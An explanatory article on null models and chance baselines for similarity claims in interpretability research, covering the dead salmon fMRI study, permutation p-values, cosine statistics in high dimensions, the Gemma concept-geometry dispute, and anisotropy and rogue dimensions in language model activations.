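# Null models and chance baselines for similarity claims in interpretability research

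## Similarity claims, null hypotheses and chance levels

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind language models and many other AI systems. Much of its evidence consists of similarity claims, which rest on a score for how alike two vectors, features or representation spaces are. For example, a researcher may find that a network's vector for honesty points in almost the same direction as its vector for truth, or that two separately trained networks arrange the same sentences in much the same pattern. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same analysis gives when the claimed relationship is absent. A null model is a procedure that generates data or networks without that relationship while keeping chosen other properties, and the scores the analysis gives on them make up the chance baseline.

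### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed the salmon photographs of humans in social situations and asked it which emotion the person in each photograph must have felt. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. The team compared the two conditions in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which the scanner divides space. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance alone, was below 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

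The error arose because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. A cut-off of 0.001 passes about one noise voxel in a thousand, so a search of 8,064 voxels should turn up about eight from noise alone. If the voxels were independent, the chance of finding none would be about 0.0003. But neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because standard processing blurs the image, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like active regions. The team then reran the comparison with two standard corrections, one limiting the familywise error rate (the probability of any false positive in the search) and the other limiting the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the findings). No voxel remained significant under either correction, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

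People often retell the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. The citation for its 2012 Ig Nobel Prize, reprinted in Improbable Research's *fMRI Brain Research* (2020), comes close to that reading because it credits the team with showing that researchers "can see meaningful brain activity anywhere — even in a dead salmon." Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, attribute the misunderstanding to the study's only brain image, which shows the active voxels before correction, while the fact that none survived appears only in the text. Because the original data had gone missing, they repeated the analysis on a second dead salmon, which faced a flashing checkerboard, and again found active voxels before correction and none after. Bennett and colleagues had written in the 2010 journal version that they intended no specific accusation against functional imaging. They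 counted 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 that already applied a correction, though only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the salmon example to neural networks, with similar tests on language models with random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons resolves the easy cases there too. In the harder cases, a finding beats one chance baseline, such as random guessing, but not a more suitable one.

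### What researchers compare

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table inside the model assigns each token an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. (Researchers also use "embedding" loosely for any vector that represents an input.) The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A second table holds one output vector per token, called its unembedding. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation entry by entry with each unembedding and sums the products. A larger sum makes that token more probable. Researchers can therefore describe a direction inside the network as lying near certain words.

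The usual similarity score for two vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each vector has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, about 0.89. Doubling b doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

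Researchers obtain the vectors they compare in several ways. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a layer's activations. The weights of a linear probe define a direction. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and each feature has its own direction.

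### From a claim to a p-value

The same template serves for all of these objects. It begins with a claim, for instance that two concept vectors are more alike than unrelated vectors would be. A test statistic turns the claim into a number, here the cosine. A null model then supplies B sets of data without the relationship, and the researcher computes the statistic on each in exactly the way used for the real data. The p-value places the observed score among the B null scores:

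p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The p-value formula (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of the B null scores that reach the observed score, is exact. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive it as follows. Let q be the true probability that a null score reaches the observed one. Given q, the number of null scores out of B that do so follows a binomial distribution. If the null hypothesis is true, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and averaging the binomial over q gives every count from 0 to B the same probability, 1/(B + 1). The probability of a count of b or fewer is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). Less formally, when there is no relationship, the observed score is one more draw from the null, as likely to rank first among the B + 1 scores as anywhere else.

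A small B still gives a valid test, but a coarse one. With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, about 0.048, which is just below the customary threshold of 0.05 and requires the observed score to exceed every null score. If one null score equals or exceeds the observed score, p rises to 2/21, about 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four null scores equal or exceed the observed one.

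A common shortcut divides the count by B without adding one to either. At B = 20 and a threshold of 0.05, this rejects a true null hypothesis whenever the count is 0 or 1, which happens 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The problem is worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each: even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple comparisons can change. The correct formula avoids this but requires more computation. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, the salmon example would need more than 161,000 null draws per voxel before any voxel could pass at 0.05. Interpretability researchers also run large searches, and the best match to a direction improves by chance alone as they examine more words.

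Drawing more shuffles does not help when the data allow only a few distinct ones. If a researcher matches four concepts in one network with the same four in another, there are only 24 ways to pair them, so p cannot fall below 1/24, about 0.042. With three concepts the smallest possible p is 1/6, so no result can reach 0.05.

### What a null model keeps and what it destroys

The value of p depends on how the null scores are generated. In the earlier example, the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) have a cosine of 8/9. One null model replaces the second vector with a random direction in three-dimensional space. The cosine is then uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the probability that it is at least 8/9 is 1/18, or about 0.056. Another null model shuffles the second vector's coordinates. The three possible arrangements, (2, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2), have cosines of 8/9, 8/9 and 1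 with the first vector. All of these are at least as high as the original cosine, so p is 1. The results differ because shuffling keeps the entries positive and similar in size, which is enough to produce a cosine of 8/9 here, while choosing a random direction does not.

The general rule in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* (Farine, 2017) is to randomize the aspect of interest and hold everything else constant, but the second part is difficult. Farine simulated a population in which females had stronger social bonds than males, then deleted 20% of the observations of females, as if dull plumage had made them easy to miss. In the remaining data, the sexes looked alike. Shuffling the sex labels on the finished network gave P = 0.85, so this unsuitable null hid the real difference. Shuffling the raw observations before building the network gave P < 0.01. This procedure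 keeps the shortage of female sightings in every shuffled dataset, so females would look less sociable than males by chance alone, and the apparent equality in the observed data differs from what chance would produce.

An unrealistic null model can also make a similarity look significant when it may be due to chance. *The Genomic HyperBrowser*, a 2010 paper on the statistics of genome data, tested whether two kinds of segment overlap along the genome more than expected by chance. A null model that ignored the dependence between neighbouring positions gave lower p-values than models that preserved more of the biological structure. Under those more realistic models, the overlap was not clearly greater than expected by chance.

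Kendiukhov (2026), in *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?*, looked for loops in the gene embeddings of scGPT, a neural network trained on gene activity in single cells. The loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue against a null that shuffles each embedding feature across genes, which keeps the spread of values in each feature but destroys the geometry. None of 24 tests was significant against a null that rewires the graph of nearest neighbours while keeping the number of neighbours each gene has. Calling the loops significant therefore means little without naming the null. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes neighbour which. The second result seems to point the other way, because rewiring changes which genes are neighbours and keeps only the neighbour counts. Failing to beat that null suggests that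 the counts are enough to produce as much loop structure, or that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

Nulls in interpretability need the same care. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, including shuffled labels, networks with random weights and random rotations of a layer's activations, and notes that "different nulls answer different questions". A random rotation preserves every angle among the activations but destroys their alignment with anything outside the layer, such as the output word vectors, so it suits the claim that a direction lies near certain words. It cannot test the claim that two concept vectors within the layer are similar, because rotating both together leaves their cosine unchanged. Every null score then equals the observed score, and p is 1 whether or not the claim is true.

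Shuffling the labels leaves the activations intact and breaks only their link to the property under study. Using a network with random weights instead preserves the architecture but removes what the network learned in training. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses small language models to predict recorded brain responses, accordingly describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with these shows whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and the fitted readout.

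### Significance and size of effect

A small p-value means that the null model rarely produces a score as high as the observed one. It is not the probability that the claim is false, and it does not measure how strong the similarity is. Suppose a probe beats its shuffled-label baseline by half a percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of two points from run to run. Over ten runs of each, the difference is not statistically significant (t ≈ 0.6). Over a thousand runs of each, the same half-point advantage gives t ≈ 5.6 and a tiny p-value.

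One remedy is to require both statistical significance and a minimum effect size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly above that of probes with shuffled labels, after correction for multiple tests, and its mean accuracy is at least 5% above theirs. The 5% threshold is a convention, but the paper states it explicitly. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that brain images display the estimated change in signal along with the test statistic. In their second salmon, the estimated change was quite low in many places where the statistic was relatively high.

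The size of an effect also needs a baseline, because many similarity scores are well above zero by chance. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measures whether an AI agent takes the same actions when it receives the same task in two languages. It estimates the chance level c by shuffling which task each record of actions belongs to, within one language. This preserves the model, the language and the lengths of the records, and removes only the match between tasks. The paper then rescales the observed agreement S as (S − c)/(1 − c), so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement across languages was 71–73% of the agreement between a model's two runs of the same task in one language before this correction, and 15–18% after it.

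A single cut-off for raw agreement could not have replaced the correction for chance. Among three of the models, the chance level ranged from 0.314 to 0.947, and both extremes came from one model, Qwen3-8B, on different benchmarks. A raw agreement of 0.96 would correct to about 0.94 on the benchmark where chance was 0.314, but to about 0.25 where it was 0.947.

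## How random directions behave in high-dimensional space

Cosines between random vectors are typically much closer to zero in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of a language model than in the earlier three-dimensional example. The simplest null model for a cosine assumes that the two vectors are independent and isotropic, meaning each is equally likely to point in any direction.

### The distribution of a chance cosine

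Rescaling two vectors or rotating them together does not change their cosine, so we can give both length 1 and turn the first onto the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate, t, of the second vector. The second vector is as likely as its opposite, so t has mean 0. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/d. The cosine therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

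The exact distribution comes from the geometry of the sphere. The points of the unit sphere whose first coordinate is t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), which shrinks as t moves away from 0. In high dimensions its surface shrinks very fast. The area of a thin band at t gives the density

f(t) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)) × (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2), for t between −1 and 1

where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to fractions and serves only to make the total probability 1. Equivalently, (1 + t)/2 has a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. At d = 3 the exponent is 0, which gives the uniform distribution of the earlier example. For large d, the last factor is close to exp(−dt²/2), the bell curve of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d.

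| Dimensions | Standard deviation | Range holding 99.7% of chance cosines | Probability of a cosine beyond ±0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.036 | ±0.108 | 0.006 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | ±0.066 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | ±0.047 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only one of the two vectors has to be drawn from an isotropic distribution. The cosine between a fixed concept vector and a random direction follows exactly this distribution, however the researcher obtained the concept vector.

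### What a small cosine is worth

Suppose a researcher finds a cosine of 0.01 between a model's vectors for honesty and politeness, in 4,096 dimensions, and concludes that the model keeps the two concepts separate. About 48% of pairs of random vectors have a cosine at least that close to 0, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence of separation. Evidence that training pushes concepts apart would have to come from many pairs whose cosines cluster around 0 with a standard deviation smaller than the 1/√d expected for random vectors.

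A small cosine can be statistically significant without showing much similarity. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 has a p-value of about one in seven billion if the directions are random, yet only 1% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. Many real embedding spaces are also uneven, so unrelated vectors have cosines well above what 1/√d suggests. The p-value also applies only to a pair chosen in advance, not to the best match among thousands of words.

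Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, used the isotropic null to study retrievers, the models that rank passages for a search engine. They subtracted the embedding of each human-written passage from that of a machine-written passage with the same meaning. The differences pointed in similar directions across datasets and also aligned with the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages in the training data. The cosines exceeded the three-standard-deviation limit for 768 dimensions. Because retriever embeddings can be uneven, the team treated that limit as an idealized reference and added a second check that randomly flips the sign of each difference. The results held up under this check, which keeps each difference on its own line in the real embedding space and randomizes only which way it points along that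 line.

### Right angles and simplices in Gemma

The isotropic null is central to a dispute over Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google with 2,048 dimensions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how the model represents categories such as mammal, bird and fish, and hierarchies in which a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. They took 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and treated each concept as the set of tokens that fall under it.

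Their theory begins with a requirement. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the odds between a mammal word and a bird word. Those odds depend on the dot product of the activation with the difference between the two words' unembeddings. The animal vector must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between any two animal words. From this Park and colleagues derive that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement:

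ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

They also predict that natural categories form simplices. A simplex generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron to k corners that span k − 1 dimensions. The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile, for example, should be the corners of a tetrahedron. The plots for Gemma showed both the right angles and the simplices.

### What whitening does

Angles between unembeddings have no fixed meaning to begin with. Anyone can transform all the unembeddings by an invertible matrix, apply the compensating transformation to the activations, and leave every output probability unchanged while changing the angles. Park and colleagues therefore had to choose a transformation, and they chose whitening:

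g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, and E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance of the unembeddings. The procedure first subtracts the mean, which centres the cloud of tokens on the origin. It then finds the cloud's principal axes and divides each token's coordinate on an axis by the standard deviation along that axis. Finally, it rotates the cloud back to its original orientation. The resulting cloud has variance 1 in every direction.

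Whitening fixes the typical angle between tokens in advance. With V tokens in d dimensions, the squares of all V² dot products between whitened vectors sum to exactly V²d, whatever the model has learned. If the vectors are equally long, the root-mean-square cosine between different tokens is √((V − d)/(d(V − 1))). For Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, this is 0.022, practically the same as for random vectors. Only the average is fixed, so related words can still have large cosines as long as most pairs do not.

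### The same pictures from random concepts

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that should not have this structure. One set contained nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. The first category begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. They also replaced Gemma's trained unembeddings with random ones. Right angles and simplices appeared in both cases, and the abstract calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

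A toy example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the argument concrete. Take six tokens, a to f, and suppose that whitening makes their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. Now invent a hierarchy: a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is the kind of blegg called a "lant". Park and colleagues' estimator starts from the average vector of a concept's words and reduces the weight of directions in which those words differ. For perpendicular vectors of equal length it gives simply the average, so ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a. The dot product of ℓ_blegg with ℓ_lant is 1/3, and so is the dot product of ℓ_blegg with itself. Hence ℓ_blegg is perpendicular to ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg, exactly as the theory of hierarchy predicts, although the hierarchy is meaningless. (The published example uses the sum a + b + c, which would give −2 instead of 0. The argument works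 with the average.)

The same arithmetic applies to a parent concept of n words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length L. The average of any subset of these vectors has a dot product of L²/n with the parent's average, which equals the squared length of the parent's average. The difference between the child's and parent's averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average whenever the child's words are among the parent's words. This holds approximately for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions because they are nearly perpendicular, and whitening makes most pairs of trained unembeddings nearly perpendicular too.

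Simplices are even easier to get. A few random points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex with probability 1, because a random point never falls exactly in the flat space through the others. The plots also show words gathered near the corners, and for random categories this too comes from the construction. A word's dot product with its own category's average is L²/n because the average includes that word, which places the word's projection at the corner.

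In a comment beneath the critique, a reader points out that the mammal words help determine the animal axis, so they would land in the upper right of the two-dimensional plot whatever they meant. The nonsense plots show that such a picture cannot distinguish real structure from random structure. This weakens the picture as evidence that Gemma has the structure, but it does not show that Gemma lacks it.

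The critique's other example, semantic opposites, is less convincing. Golechha and colleagues plotted words for joy against an axis for sadness, found them spread around zero, and objected that opposites should have negative cosines. Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the plot contained no estimate of a joy vector at all. Estimated from the same word lists, the joy and sadness vectors had a cosine of 0.2246, and the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.6818, nowhere near a right angle. Under the isotropic null, 0.2246 is about ten standard deviations above 0. That is a plausible result for two emotions, which often turn up in similar sentences, though any word that appears on both lists would also raise the cosine. (The lists for anger and disgust, for instance, both include "displeasure" and "disdain".)

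### The revised controls

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version added several. One replaces each concept's parent with a randomly selected concept. The cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent is then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that high-dimensional geometry alone does not explain the right angles. This control is weaker than it looks because purely random vectors would also give a cosine far from 0. If ℓ_parent and ℓ_child are unrelated, perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The control does show that a child's vector shares something with its real parent's vector, but shared words are enough to ensure that.

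A better control shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens. In Park's example, a child concept might then consist of dog, sandwich and running, and its parent of those three plus France, scientist and diamond. The shuffle removes the shared meaning but keeps the child's words a subset of the parent's. The right angles remained after this shuffle, as the arithmetic above predicts, so finding them in the unshuffled data is not evidence of semantic structure.

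Park and colleagues then broke the subset relation by estimating each concept from its own independent sample of 70% of its words. If the word vectors are perpendicular, the parent's sample now includes only about 70% of the words in the child's sample, so the dot product of the two averages falls to 0.7 of the parent's squared length and the right angle becomes obtuse. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is about −0.24. The shuffled unembeddings did lose their right angles, and Park and colleagues note that a cosine of −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions. The real unembeddings kept their right angles, probably because real mammal words share a component that nonsense categories lack, so a 70% sample of them has nearly the same average as the whole set.

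A test on held-out words is the clearest result that the critique does not affect. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled unembeddings, the held-out members also fell to about 0. A list that begins with toaster and penguin should fail this test, since the average of its words can't be used to predict the next one.

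Sibling concepts are also more similar than they are after shuffling, which makes them nearly perpendicular. Mammal and bird have similar vectors in Gemma, as expected if both contain the animal vector, and across the noun hierarchy the cosines follow distance in WordNet. Parents and children remain similar after shuffling, again because they share words.

An intervention test in the same paper is less convincing. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds between mammal and reptile words changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Two other hierarchies gave the same pattern. For any prompt, the change equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, so the test measures the same geometry again. In a whitened space, any vector of length 1 changes the log-odds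 between randomly chosen words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so a random direction would also give a tiny off-target average. Even the large on-target effect needs held-out words or a shuffled baseline, and the reported table has neither. If the same words were used to build and test the vector, two random sets of a hundred words, with vectors of average length, would produce a change of about 6.4.

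The simplex result is no longer much of a finding in its own right. In reply, Park emphasizes giving concept vectors a magnitude as well as a direction, and concedes that the words are slightly dispersed around the corners where theory would concentrate them. In the conference talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) describe categories as polytopes, meaning the solid figure that a category's vectors enclose. Any finite set of vectors encloses one, so this description doesn't rule anything out. The testable claim is that new members of a category land near its corner, and the held-out words support it.

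### Word statistics as a rival explanation

High dimension and whitening therefore don't fully explain the hierarchy in the unembeddings, but it may still require no special mechanism. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet also occur near each other more often in text. In their organism example, the fitted strength of this association falls by about 70% with each step through the hierarchy. They prove that, on an idealized tree, any positive association that weakens with distance makes the main axes of variation separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For the organisms, the first axis is nearly constant, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

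Nava and Wyart found this pattern in Gemma-2B's unembeddings and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence alone. Shuffling the unembeddings cannot distinguish their co-occurrence account from one in which the model has a dedicated way of encoding "is a kind of", because it destroys the traces of co-occurrence along with every other difference between words. A null model that could distinguish the two accounts would have to preserve how often words occur together while removing the hierarchy, which is difficult because co-occurrence and hierarchy are so closely correlated.

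## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Whitening makes Gemma's unembeddings roughly isotropic, but researchers more often compare raw activations, which are rarely isotropic. The activations for two unrelated inputs can easily have a cosine of 0.5 or more, for two reasons. The activations may all share a large component, which raises the average chance cosine. They may also vary much more in some directions than in others, which widens the spread around that average.

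### Chance cosines in an uneven space

Let x and y be the activations for two unrelated inputs, drawn independently from a cloud of vectors with mean μ. Write x = μ + u and y = μ + v, so that the deviations u and v average to zero. Then

x·y = |μ|² + μ·u + μ·v + u·v

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves an expected dot product of |μ|². The squared length of each vector averages |μ|² + T, where T is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If the vectors have similar lengths,

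expected cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + T)

The average cosine depends on the length of the mean vector, not its direction, so a single coordinate with a large mean can make it high. In 4,096 dimensions where every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the total variance T is 4,096. If one coordinate has a mean of 64 and the others have a mean of zero, |μ|² is also 4,096, and unrelated vectors have an expected cosine of 0.5.

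Centering, which subtracts μ from every vector, removes this offset and leaves only u·v. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. Along axis i, u and v have independent coordinates with variance λᵢ, so their product has variance λᵢ². The products on different axes are uncorrelated, so the variance of u·v is the sum of the λᵢ². The two lengths multiply to about the sum of the λᵢ. Hence, after centering,

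standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = 1/√PR, where PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal, which recovers the isotropic null's 1/√d, and 1 when a single axis holds all the variance.

Suppose two centered vectors with 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of 0.08. Under the isotropic null, the standard deviation is 1/64, so the cosine is about 5 standard deviations above zero, with a two-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. If the participation ratio is 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the same cosine is only 0.8 standard deviations above zero. About 42% of unrelated pairs would have a cosine at least that far from zero.

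A representation can have a participation ratio near 100 even when it uses thousands of dimensions. If one of 4,096 axes holds 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the ratio is about 98.

Both formulas become less accurate when one direction dominates, because vector lengths then vary a lot. A researcher can avoid the approximation by drawing many pairs of unrelated inputs and using the distribution of cosines between their vectors as the chance baseline.

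### Random words in GPT-2

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy, the uneven spread of embeddings, as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer.

A cosine should therefore be compared with the average for random words in the same layer. For example, if a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words in that layer average 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are, even though 0.95 seems to show a nearly constant representation. Ethayarajh estimated a separate baseline for each layer from 1,000 random words and subtracted it. After this correction, a word's occurrences were less alike in higher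 layers, and in GPT-2 words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words.

Subtracting the average cosine similarity corrects for the shared component, but the corrected score still varies for the same reasons as the raw cosine. With a baseline of 0.99, the corrected score also cannot exceed 0.01. A few coordinates turned out to account for much of the variation in both scores.

### Similarity from a single coordinate

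Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine of x and y into a sum over coordinates, where coordinate i contributes xᵢyᵢ / (|x||y|). They averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for every layer of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. These models have 768 coordinates per layer, so if all contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the total.

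Timkey and van Schijndel use the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates whose very large mean or variance dominates cosine similarity. In XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.0% of the expected cosine in layer 10, and one supplied 99.6% in layer 11. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied about 27% each. The largest share for any coordinate in word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, was 3.1%.

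In XLNet's last layer, one rogue coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the rogue coordinate were constant, the formula for the expected cosine would give about 0.99. The measured average cosine is lower, at 0.884, which fits the finding that this coordinate also has exceptionally high variance.

A large constant coordinate pushes every cosine towards 1, but the other coordinates still largely determine which pairs score higher. A coordinate with large variance determines the ranking itself. To find out which was the case, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top one, three or five coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the original ones. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new cosines explain.

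| Model and layer | r² with one coordinate removed | r² with three removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, the cosine over all 768 coordinates is nearly unrelated to the cosine without the largest coordinate. Removing only the largest coordinate is a poor check, because in GPT-2 this seems to have little effect until the second and third largest are removed too.

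Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the top five coordinates. The average cosine between random tokens never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model. Occurrences of the same word were consistently more alike than random words, even in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the full vectors had shown no difference. So the apparent loss of word identity in those layers was an artifact of the measure. Much of the similarity from the rogue dimensions reflected position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, for example, pairs of tokens that each came first in their text had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

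### Effects on the model's behaviour

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the rogue dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also have a large effect on a model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine hardly changed the predictions, so cosine may not be a fair summary of what these models do. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

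In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled a few outlier coordinates in every layer at once. RoBERTa's prediction loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling the same number of random coordinates left it at 2.00. This is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's result, because a coordinate can matter far more than a typical one when disabled throughout the network and still influence a late layer's predictions much less than its 99% share of the cosine would suggest. Timkey and van Schijndel also report that zeroing a rogue dimension often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

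A later experiment helps to reconcile the two results. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied individual activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a magnitude of about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Setting four such activations to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these activations being large but not on their varying between inputs, which makes them almost useless as evidence that two inputs are alike.

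Unlike rogue dimensions, massive activations occur at only a few tokens, usually the first one and sometimes punctuation. In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, Sun and colleagues found none in the coordinates that are large across many tokens. Massive activations can still ruin a comparison of averages. If LLaMA2-7B's activations are averaged over a 20-token prompt that includes the first token, an activation of 2,600 there contributes 130 to one coordinate of the average, so any two such prompts look nearly identical. Subtracting one average from another cancels this only if the prompts are equally long. With 20 tokens in one and 22 in the other, a difference of about 12 remains in that coordinate, still very large compared with the median activation magnitude of 0.2. Leaving out the first token avoids most of the problem in models whose massive activations occur there.

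### Competing accounts of the cause

Researchers have proposed several causes, partly because they have been explaining different things: a shared mean, a few large coordinates, or isolated huge activations.

The earliest explanations of anisotropy point to uneven word frequency. Each training step pushes the output vectors of all tokens except the correct next one away from the current activation. Rare tokens are seldom the correct one, so their vectors receive little besides these pushes and all drift in the same direction. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of BERT's and RoBERTa's outlier coordinates correlated with token frequency in the training text much more strongly than random coordinates did. With its outliers disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare ones too seldom.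 This is good evidence that the coordinates carry information about frequency, but weaker evidence that frequency created them, because the title's "driven by" rests mostly on correlations in trained models.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy where word frequency could not easily explain it. They found it even in transformers that process characters or raw bytes. Every layer of every speech transformer they tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Vision transformers varied, and one seemed isotropic, as did most convolutional image models.

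Godey and colleagues' explanation concerns attention, the step in which each token draws information from other tokens. A token's query vector is compared with the other tokens' key vectors by dot product, and large differences between the products concentrate its attention on a few of those tokens. In BERT models saved at intervals during training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. They also found that adding a shared component to the inputs of an untrained layer made its attention more concentrated.

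The two accounts may well both be right, about different phenomena. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier coordinates in Wav2Vec, a speech model with a very small vocabulary, while Godey and colleagues found clear anisotropy in its 2020 version, wav2vec 2.0. A shared mean spread over many coordinates would produce exactly this combination. (Puccetti and colleagues' definition of an outlier also requires that removing it harms performance, so a large but harmless coordinate would not count.)

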